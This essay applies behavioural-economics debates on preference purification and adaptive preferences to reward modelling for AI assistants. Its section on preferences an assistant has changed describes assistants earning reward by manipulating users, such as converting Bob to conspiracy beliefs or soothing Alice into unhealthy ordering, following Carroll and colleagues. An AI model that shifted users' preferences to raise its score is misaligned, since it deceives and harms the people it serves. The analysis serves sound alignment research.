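Many behavioural economists make the stronger claim that their corrections recover what a person really prefers. When people's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant to their interests, these economists treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that these underlying preferences exist.

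In one experiment, students who could choose either a coffee mug or money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Better reasoning may not settle such questions either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts leave open which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination and taking the one in front.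 Correcting every error in Joe's reasoning therefore might not stop his choice from depending on the display.

An economist who reports that Joe really prefers fruit has assumed that a perfectly consistent chooser is trapped inside him. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this chooser the inner rational agent. They argue that psychologists can explain Joe's choice without it, by how the display directs his attention, and that calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

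The critics accept some corrections. Energy companies may sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because which tariff is cheapest doesn't depend on what the customer believes. The critics also accept what they call regularisation, which means tidying up inconsistent preferences. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to make his conflicting survey answers consistent before she can use them, but she needn't claim to have found what he wanted all along.

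Every ordinary reward model regularises in this sense, because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No three scores can match all three majority preferences, so training produces a compromise. This is harmless as long as nobody describes the compromise as the raters' true preference.

### Replies to the charge

The critics took the phrase "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that preferences are evidence of wellbeing and don't constitute it. On this view, it is enough to have reasons for trusting some choices more than others, without finding a hidden preference. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, objects that the evidential view doesn't favour any one measure over another, so a developer who adopts it needs separate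 grounds for preferring, say, hindsight ratings to immediate ones. The shopping trial provided such grounds, because the researchers could compare both kinds of rating with how well each purchase met the customer's requirement.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts much of the charge. Like the man with the glass of acid, Gertrude in *Hamlet* makes a mistake by her own preferences when she drinks wine she doesn't know is poisoned. Hausman contrasts her with a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night, knowing what is in it and what it might do to her, and regrets it on Wednesday morning. He thinks an economist who calls Wednesday's preference the true one is inventing a preference ordering rather than correcting one she already has. He still wants employers to enrol staff in pension plans by default,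 but he justifies this openly on the grounds that saving is prudent for most people.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid relying on hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, their method ranks one option above another only if the person makes the same choice however the options are presented. If Joe always takes fruit over crisps but switches between fruit and cake, fruit ranks above crisps, and fruit and cake stay unranked. The analyst can rank more options by discarding choices that people made when they couldn't take in the information. Value judgments may re-enter at that step, because somebody has to decide which conditions count as an impairment.

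Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether this works. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers the criticisms, and *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that the choice-based method survives them if economists rethink its foundations. Sugden (2021) maintains that most work in the field still relies on the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes another defence, which requires people's preferences to be consistent but assumes nothing about an inner agent. This avoids the psychological objection but seems to leave the mug problem unsolved, since a student could become consistent by settling on either price.

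Whatever economists decide, developers can also leave some options unranked and train only on the comparisons that hold up.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a different test for nudges, which steer people without removing options. A nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of a heart patient whose doctor texts him reminders to take pills he already wants to take. Sunstein compares such help to a GPS device, which gives drivers a route to the destination they have chosen.

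Sunstein concedes that the test gives no single answer when the nudge produces the preference. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if she stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Either way, he thinks he is better off. Sunstein would then ask directly which outcome serves Thomas better, or look at what informed people usually choose when they have to decide for themselves.

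Sugden (2016) objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. The broader reading covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The narrower one gives people's own judgement some authority, but it mainly covers people who admit to a problem with self-control. Sunstein replies that he accepts mild paternalism and wants the test to constrain it. He also asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control problem, and 70% said they did. He first told them that many people believe they have one, which probably raised the figure. Someone can also admit to weak self-control without accepting a particular correction.

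### Where values enter a reward model

More data doesn't remove the need for these judgements. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a developer who wants a system to learn values from behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to include. The table lists other decisions a developer makes when correcting preferences, with a way to vary each.

| Decision | How it could tilt the café scores | A variation to try |
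|---|---|---|
| Which facts raters see | Closure rates favour caution, and stories of people who regret never trying favour boldness | Another accurate briefing |
| How long raters reflect | Excitement may fade overnight, but so may courage | Ratings after two minutes, a day and a week |
| What counts as a bias | Correcting for optimism favours her job, and correcting for attachment to the status quo favours the café | Each correction alone, and neither |
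| How raters respond | Comparing two answers can give a different order from scoring each alone | Both methods |
| Which model plays the informed user | Models may lean towards different values | Models from several developers |

The choice of which bias to correct is easy to overlook because the corrections sound technical. Infante and colleagues quote a list of decision-making flaws from Hausman's 2012 book that includes exaggerated optimism and status quo bias. Citing respectable psychology, someone who wants the café user to stay in her job can correct for her optimism, and someone who wants her to leave can correct for her attachment to a salary.

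The response method also has a well-established effect on which option people appear to prefer. Infante and colleagues note that people sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher value on the other when they price each separately. Neither method is obviously biased, so a developer who collects only comparisons has unknowingly settled some close cases by using that method.

### The values that reward models inherit

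Reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They ranked possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by the score each model gave them. They compared words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

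When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 SD). On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. In 2025, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models from one developer. Although both had learned from the same preference data, the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

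Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training but never closed. Closing it seemed to take at least 100,000 or so. Even then, versions built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from both. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, possibly because their method preserves more of the original language model.

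These results mostly concern single words, so they don't show how much a leaning towards "freedom" would change the score of advice about resigning. But the underlying language models had the same leanings before anyone turned them into reward models. An AI judge is also a language model, so it probably has similar leanings. If a developer asks one to play the informed café user, its view of how to weigh independence against family may come from the choice of base model rather than from anything about her.

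### How to check a correction

A developer can't remove every value judgement but can find out which rankings depend on one. The check has four steps.

1. **Write down each correction**, with the reason for it and the answer it is likely to favour.
2. **Vary it within reason.** Choose the variations before seeing any results, and include some that a well-informed critic would have picked.
3. **Recompute the ranking** under each variation, and note which pairs of answers change places.
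4. **Ask users whether they accept the correction**, on more than one occasion, and offer some of them the opposite correction.

The fourth step needs these precautions because people's approval can depend on context as much as their choices do. Infante and colleagues describe Joe looking in the mirror and regretting the cake. In the cafeteria, he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. A developer who asks Joe only at the mirror will conclude that he accepts being steered towards fruit. Testing the opposite correction identifies people like Thomas, who approve of whichever advice they get. If 80% of users accept a correction for optimism and 78% of a similar group accept one for excessive caution, their approval is no reason to choose either correction.

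Suppose a developer recruits raters with modest savings who are thinking of starting a business. Before comparing the answers, half read that six in ten cafés like the user's close within five years, and that owners who close typically lose most of their savings. The other half read that four in ten are still open after five years, and that most people who left a job to open one would do it again, including many whose cafés closed. The numbers are invented, but both briefings could be true together, and a careful person could defend either.

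| Briefing | Prefer B to A | Score gap (B − A) | Prefer C to A | Score gap (C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures and losses | 80% | 1.39 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Survival and owners' views | 65% | 0.62 | 30% | −0.85 |

Answer B, which writes the letter and names two risks, ranks above the praise in Answer A under both briefings, but the order of A and C depends on the briefing. Mixing the briefings across raters doesn't solve the problem, because C beats A only if more than two-thirds of raters see the closure figures. With a weak penalty, training then magnifies whichever order the briefing produced.

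The developer can train on the preference for B over A if users also accept hearing about risks they didn't ask about. The developer should leave the comparison between A and C out of the training data or settle it with a published rule, such as never withholding help with a lawful letter. People could then dispute the rule as a decision about paternalism, which they couldn't do if the developer called it a finding about informed users.

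A ranking that passes the check may still reflect the developer's values if every variation shares the same assumption. For example, if all the briefings are about money, comparing them won't show how much the ranking depends on assuming that money is what matters. This is a reason to let a critic choose some of the variations.

### Facts, aims and impulses

Correcting a factual error doesn't replace the user's values when she would acknowledge the error and the fact matters to something she already wants. Gertrude's wine and the energy tariffs both qualify. So would telling the café user that her lease forbids cooking on the premises, because she can check the lease and the correction serves her aim of running a café. Developers can justify such a correction without assuming an inner rational agent, because it leaves her preferences as they are.

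Correcting a user's aim risks replacing her values. Suppose a user says she knows the café she plans to open will probably lose money, has set a limit on what she will spend, and wants to try it anyway. A developer who scores the assistant's answers as if she wanted financial security has replaced her aim with another. The developer can't justify this by calling security her informed preference, because she already has the information. Security might still be better for her, but the developer would have to argue for that openly.

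Impulses are harder to classify, and much depends on who identifies them. If she told the assistant in March that she tends to resign in anger and asked it to slow her down, it follows her own instruction when it asks a question before writing her resignation letter. If only the developer thinks she is being impulsive, she is in the same position as the woman with the mousse, and her preferences don't show which of her moods should count.

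## How to treat preferences formed under hardship

Supplying a missing fact helps only if the person's preference responds to it. Some people have stopped wanting things because they couldn't have them, and telling them more about those things may not change what they want. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person formed it because her options were poor. A developer who rewards answers that satisfy such preferences trains the assistant to offer people only the little they have come to expect, but overruling the preferences may insult someone who has made a good life in hard circumstances.

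### Sour grapes and deliberate adjustment

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster uses the story to argue against theories that judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. Under such a theory, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

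Elster contrasts sour grapes with deliberately changing one's aims, which he calls character planning. A man who fails to get a promotion he coveted may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the situation. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Or he may notice that he is frustrated, understand why, and set out to enjoy the free time that his lesser job allows. This is character planning, because he acts on a wish about what to want. Sour grapes happens "behind my back", because wanting the impossible is painful and the mind finds a way to stop.

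Sour grapes and character planning often differ in their results too. In sour grapes, people usually think less of what they can't have, while in character planning they find more to like in what they can. Sour grapes also tends to go too far, so people end up wanting less than they could have had. But Elster concedes that, in general, only the actual history of a want shows which process produced it.

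The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with people who, unlike the fox with the grapes, live in circumstances that kept them from ever wanting something. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) reports his best-known example, a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, who tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. Nussbaum also describes women she met in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and were petitioning local officials for water and electricity.

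The survey is striking, but later evidence is mixed. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) identifies one published test of Sen's view on Indian household data, by Subramanian and colleagues in 2009. They found that people with no education reported more illness than the most educated, the reverse of what Sen's view predicts. Comparisons between states fit his view better. People in Kerala report more illness than the national average and people in Bihar less, although Keralans live longer. Keralans also see doctors more, so they learn the names of their illnesses. Some deprived people clearly under-report their troubles, but a developer can't assume that any particular poor user is doing so.

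### Why information may not undo the adjustment

Hardship can make stated preferences a poor guide to wellbeing. A tenant who expects nothing from her landlord may sincerely give top marks to an answer about living with mould, without noticing that it leaves out how to make him remove it. Elster observes that satisfaction that comes from resignation may be indistinguishable from any other satisfaction when measured.

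Informed preferences sometimes solve the problem, because the tenant may only need to be told her rights. But the discouraging belief may be true. Nussbaum cites the economist Gary Becker, who argued that prejudice can be self-fulfilling. If employers and teachers expect little of a group, its members invest less in education and training, and then really are less productive. A woman in that position who thinks she has little chance of a better job may be right, and she would still think so if she were fully informed.

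People in hardship may also lack something other than information. Jayamma, a labourer in a brick kiln, knew that women there did heavier work than men for lower pay. Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband, knew that the violence was painful and bad. According to Nussbaum, both women lacked the idea that they had a right to something better. Harsanyi's version of informed preference, which requires a state of mind suited to choosing, might cover such cases if it included freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, but adding those conditions would build value judgments into the account.

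Nussbaum's example of poor self-employed women in Ahmedabad illustrates the same point. The women watched films of others like them doing new things, and gained the confidence to try. We call that an improvement, but we wouldn't if the films had taught them to stay indoors all day. Both sets of films would have changed what the women wanted by showing them other women's lives, and Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal rule separates the good change from the bad one.

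Asking people again after they have tried the alternative can also mislead, because their hindsight rating may only reflect what they have got used to. Elster considers a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he lives there. If he has learned something about city life, his new preference deserves more weight and should survive a move back. If he has merely got used to the city, his preference will reverse when he moves back.

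Undoing an adjustment can also make people less satisfied. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army in the Second World War, that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. One explanation is that better chances stopped them from dismissing promotion as sour grapes. To see how this affects a reward, suppose a woman rates her job 7 out of 10, then hears of a better one and moves. She now rates the new job 6 and says the old one was a 4.

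| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knew of the alternative | 7 | – |
| After she moved | 4 | 6 |

She prefers the new job by two points and wouldn't go back, but her satisfaction has fallen from 7 to 6. A developer who rewards satisfaction alone will therefore train the assistant to keep quiet. Elster thinks a theory with this result must be wrong, because the smallest loss of welfare can't always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. A hedonist has to disagree with him, but should recognise that the same reasoning also supports giving people tranquillisers.

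### Three ways to pick out a suspect preference

Philosophers disagree about which preferences adjusted to hardship deserve suspicion. Some look at how the preference arose. Elster, for example, checks whether the person could have done otherwise. If she wants to stay in her situation and knows she is free to stay or leave, then a lack of options didn't shape her preference, though something else, such as flattery or habit, may have.

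It is harder to explain why an unnoticed process should be worse than a deliberate one. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that we form most preferences unconsciously, and nobody thinks that preferences such as the desire to eat or sleep threaten our autonomy. He locates the fault in covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox who scorns the grapes he can't reach is under covert influence, because his contempt would be hard to keep up if he saw where it came from. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed this way. *Sour grapes and character planning* offers another criterion, which is that deliberate planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. Applying any of these proposals requires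 knowing more about a user's history or other preferences than a single conversation usually reveals.

Others judge a preference by its content. Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world when she found that she couldn't be, and most short people who dream of playing professional basketball give that up too. These adjustments to a lack of options are rarely deliberate, but they seem healthy. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma's case is different because Jayamma had given up something that people have a right to. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) considers both content and history. A preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that discourage flourishing, and we expect it to change in better ones. The last criterion is a prediction that can turn out false, and Khader wants aid workers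 to treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis to discuss with the person concerned.

A content test has the large practical advantage that a developer can apply it to a transcript. But it requires a list of basic goods that somebody has to defend. Nussbaum is also writing about what constitutions should guarantee, and she wants people to have certain opportunities, whether or not they use them. Her argument falls far short of justifying an assistant that overrules a user's decisions about her own week.

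The remaining approach relies on the person's own appraisal of the preference. Bruckner, who thinks many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, takes this approach. It is close to Gerald Dworkin's idea of autonomy, which Colburn quotes, as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. This approach shows users the most respect, but it fails in a case that Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. On reflection she endorses the obedience, though most of us would say that her reluctance was healthier.

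Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. The opera singer supports him, since she adapted and nothing went wrong. A rich heiress with every option might also prefer to go without medical treatment because she believes she doesn't deserve it. Her preference would be as worrying as any of Nussbaum's examples, though scarcity had nothing to do with it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) disputes Dorsey's conclusion and locates the fault in irrationality. Dorsey's advice seems right for labelling either way. An annotator who knows only that a preference is adaptive knows where it came from, but not whether the user has a false belief, is afraid, or lacks something she needs, and these call for different answers.

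### What disabled people report

The most serious case against discounting adjusted preferences comes from disability. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Outsiders tend to expect much less. For *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 practising US doctors, and 82.4% said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people.

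Both figures can be true, because more than half of a group can report good lives while the group does worse on average. The doctors may therefore have been partly right. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, a 2005 study by Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, compares patients with healthy people more directly. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people recorded their mood whenever a handheld computer prompted them. The patients were about as happy as the healthy group, though healthy people had expected them to be much less happy. Recording moods as they occur also partly answers the suspicion that patients call a bad life good because they have lowered their standards, since it doesn't ask them to judge their lives as a whole.

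In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and her book *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes answers the objection that the patients have merely adapted. She argues that dismissing someone's contentment with being disabled as adaptive assumes that being disabled is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let a bigot dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay. Barnes also thinks the dismissal wrongs people by treating them as unreliable witnesses to their own lives because of the group they belong to.

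I find no good reply to the first half of that argument on behalf of a formation test.

A content test works a little better because it can identify a particular loss, such as untreated pain or a home that a wheelchair user can't leave. Many disabled people themselves object to these losses. But the test can't treat the impairment itself as proof that something is missing.

In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that former colostomy patients placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that both standpoints can be sound, because some experiences transform the people who have them. The same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and good for her from another. An assistant helps the person writing to it now, which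 is a reason to start from her present standpoint.

### What to put on the label

Contentment is weak evidence in both directions. A developer who takes it as proof that nothing is wrong will miss the women in Andhra Pradesh, and one who takes it as a symptom has made the diagnosis impossible to refute. It is better to leave the user's rating as it is and have annotators record three further things about the conversation:

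- **Beliefs about options.** Does the request depend on a claim about what is available to her, and is there a specific reason to doubt it?
- **Basic losses.** Does she describe going without something like safety, food, treatment or wages she has earned?
- **Her own view.** Has she said that she chose this aim or stands by it?

Annotators should answer from what the user wrote, and never from her income, sex or diagnosis. No field should say "adaptive preference".

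The choice of raters matters as much as the form. If hired raters share the doctors' expectations, they will tend to prefer answers that treat disabled users' lives as something to escape, even when those users like their lives. For conversations about living with a condition, developers should recruit raters who have it and check whether their rankings differ from other raters' rankings.

### The job she thinks is all she can get

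A hotel cleaner tells an assistant that her job is the only one she can get, and asks for help being content with it. One answer gives her that help. A second gives the same help, then adds that hotel supervisor jobs often don't require a diploma and offers to look at some with her. A third tells her she is settling for too little and sends a job-search plan instead.

Her request looks much more like character planning than sour grapes, because she knows that she is frustrated and wants to change what she wants. The weak point is her belief about the alternatives. Elster's check requires that she know she is free to leave, so a formation test favours the second answer. If her pay is fair and the work is safe, a content test barely separates the first two answers. If she mentions that her employer withholds part of her wages, it clearly favours an answer that tells her she can claim the money.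 An endorsement test favours the first answer because she has stated her aim, but it would favour the second if she would want to know about the supervisor posts before settling.

The second answer should get the highest label because it corrects a belief and leaves her aim alone, and she can ignore the extra sentence. The help with contentment should take the form that Elster associates with planning. It should suggest what she might enjoy about her colleagues or her free afternoons rather than tell her that supervisors are miserable, which would encourage sour grapes.

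Mentioning the option will irritate some users, and others will learn of a job they then fail to get. Suppose that 5 in 100 users told about the option end up in a better job worth 20 units of wellbeing to each, and the other 95 each lose half a unit. The net gain is 100 − 47.5 = 52.5 units. These numbers are invented, so a developer would have to estimate the real ones, and the result could be a net loss.

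### The man who has changed his aims

A man with multiple sclerosis who used to run marathons now cares most about his choir. He asks an assistant for a rehearsal schedule that allows for his fatigue. The assistant can write only the schedule, write it and mention wheelchair racing, or urge him to ask about rehabilitation so that he might run again.

Elster's check gives a poor result here. The man isn't free to run marathons, so he can never show that necessity didn't shape his love of singing, however carefully he thought about it. A strict formation test would therefore have to favour one of the other two answers. A content test favours the schedule, because singing with friends includes companionship and achievement, unless the test's list of goods counts athletic ability separately. An endorsement test also favours the schedule.

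The plain schedule should rank first here. He hasn't said that singing is all he can do, so there is no belief to correct, and he has very probably heard of wheelchair racing. If 1 user in 100 gained 20 units from the suggestion and the other 99 each lost 2 from hearing once more that their lives need fixing, the net loss would be 178 units. That figure leaves out the wrong Barnes describes, which is more than annoyance.

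So the assistant should not always mention options, even if it still helps as asked. It should mention one when the request rests on a doubtful belief about what is available, or when the user describes a basic loss that she could do something about. It should be specific, mention the option only once, and help whether or not she takes it up. If the man had written that he gave up swimming because no pool near him had a hoist, and a nearby pool had since installed one, the assistant should tell him and then write the schedule.

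Developers should put both conversations in the training data. A reward model trained only on the cleaner's conversation may learn to always reward suggesting alternatives, and the assistant will then suggest them to the singer.

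## How to treat preferences the assistant has changed

An assistant, like hardship, can change what people want. It can do so through what it tells them, what it praises and what it leaves out. If users' later approval determines the assistant's reward, the highest-scoring answers may be the ones that change what users want. A reward with this property creates an influence incentive.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes them and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been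 horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. Measuring her satisfaction more accurately wouldn't help, because the developer would still have to decide whether the reward should follow her earlier judgement or her later one.

### When changing the user pays

Engineers often describe a task like the assistant's as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The reward function is fixed, which leaves no room for a user who changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues add that possibility and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP:

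M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- **S** is the set of states of the world, and **A** is the set of actions.
- **Θ** is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)** is the score that the person in state θ gives to that step.

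Because T covers θ as well as s, the assistant's actions can change the person who judges them. A person in one state can also score steps taken while she is in another, just as someone sober can have a view about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

In the main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the assistant can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, he rates being shown conspiracy theories −100 and being left alone 10. As a believer, he rates being shown them 100 and being left alone −100. The table adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step.

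| Number of steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Bob objects strongly to the first influencing step but approves of each later one, so influencing him yields a higher total score from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for an assistant that can irreversibly switch a person from one outlook to another. If the person's long-run average score after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, switching maximizes the total score over any long enough period.

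Higher scores don't necessarily mean that anyone wants the change. In another of their examples, the person would rather be left alone both before and after the influence, but afterwards she scores everything higher. Adding up her scores therefore favours influencing her at every step except the last, because the influence raises the scores she gives later.

A developer could train the assistant to consider only the next step. It would then leave the original Bob alone, because the first step scores 110 points less than doing nothing. But some influence earns reward immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, increases engagement at first but later leaves readers disillusioned, and a system that considers only the next step will keep choosing it.

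Developers may also be optimising over a longer period than they realise. Suppose a company scores each answer by how often it expects the user to return over the next month, picks the highest-scoring answer, retrains its predictor on what users did, and repeats. Although the company chooses one answer at a time, the label it predicts covers a month. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this loop produces the same behaviour as training over the whole period. They say YouTube's recommender used a similar set-up in 2016, with watch time for the whole session as the label.

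Ratings collected a year after the advice also reward an assistant for changing the people who give them. Hindsight simulation doesn't prevent this if the score comes from a real user whose tastes the assistant has changed.

### Why the user's first preferences can't settle the matter

One remedy is to score every step by what the user wanted at the start, so that the assistant earns no reward for changing the user's preferences later. This protects Bob if the developer asks what he wants before he starts believing conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer, the assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again doesn't necessarily help, because a believer will repeat his request. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

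Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Under his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then hate it and score every step −10. The assistant changes Derek's preferences in order to satisfy his initial ones.

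A defender can say that Derek knew poetry wouldn't make him happy and chose it anyway, so a friend might reasonably encourage him to try. That seems to justify the initial encouragement, but it doesn't justify pushing him for years after he has found out what the life is like and wants to leave.

An assistant that updates its picture of the user can still hold her back if it updates too slowly. In a mathematical model from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values, her assistant's picture of them, and the values that suit her circumstances as points in a space. Circumstances move and the user learns from them, while the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, which trails behind. Ignoring other people's influence and random variation, their equations imply that in steady change the user lags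 behind her circumstances by

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ),

where v is how fast circumstances move, w is how fast she learns from them, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture. With v = 1 and w = 0.5, she is 2 units behind without an assistant. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, she is 6 units behind. Raising λ to 0.4 reduces the lag to 3.

The user may not notice, because in this model she trusts the assistant as long as its picture of her matches her values, even when both are out of date. But the model assumes that people do better the more closely their values fit their circumstances. This is doubtful when the circumstances are bad, since it would count adapting to hardship as success. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Their result is a warning about stale user profiles, but it doesn't show how much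 real assistants hold people back.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. They match most of these objectives to existing methods, but only approximately, because few developers have said how their methods should handle users whose preferences change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it resembles | How it fails |
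|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | Recommenders trained to maximize engagement over many steps | Turns Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Standard training on human feedback | Ignores all earlier objections, so it influences Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Learning a reward model once, then training on long simulated conversations | Locks in a bad start, and pushes Derek into poetry |
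| Natural-shift reward | That of the person she would have become without the assistant | Some research proposals for limiting influence | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained reward | The person's at each step, with a ban on altering how she would have changed | New proposal | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Most deployed recommenders, and standard training on human feedback if each answer is one step | Favours clickbait, and pushes Derek |
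| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person's, for every step | Correcting for biases, or coherent extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the version, and the assistant may still push her away from it |
| Every version must agree | That of every version the assistant could bring about | New proposal | Often allows only doing nothing |

Standard training on human feedback appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges the answer at the end, when it may already have flattered or misled her. If each answer is a step, the training considers only the next answer.

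The last rule is the most cautious. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no assistant) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that version θ of the person expects to give. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rather that Taylor did either than stay stuck, so the assistant may encourage either career. But the rule gives a veto to every version the assistant could produce, including versions that only manipulation would produce. A believing Bob could therefore veto an answer that teaches the original Bob to check his sources.

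The comparison gives a developer good reason not to rely on any one of the eight objectives in every setting, but it doesn't prove that every rule would fail. Carroll and colleagues chose the objectives and the scores in the examples, and they describe their verdicts on which results are acceptable as judgement calls. They also point to other options, such as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want, though someone would have to set the weights.

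Their most general argument compares Bob with Diana, who is slumped on the sofa scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge −100 while tired and 100 once energized. Her scores match Bob's exactly, yet many people would side with the energized Diana and the original Bob. No rule that considers only the scores and how actions change them can match both judgments.

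That limit doesn't apply to a rule with more information. For example, a developer can include the fact that Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't. The model also can't directly express what a person thinks about being changed, as opposed to what she thinks of the assistant's actions. Choosing the rule is the hard part, because Carroll and colleagues show that once it is chosen, any Dynamic Reward MDP can be converted into an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward.

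### Training on simulated users' approval

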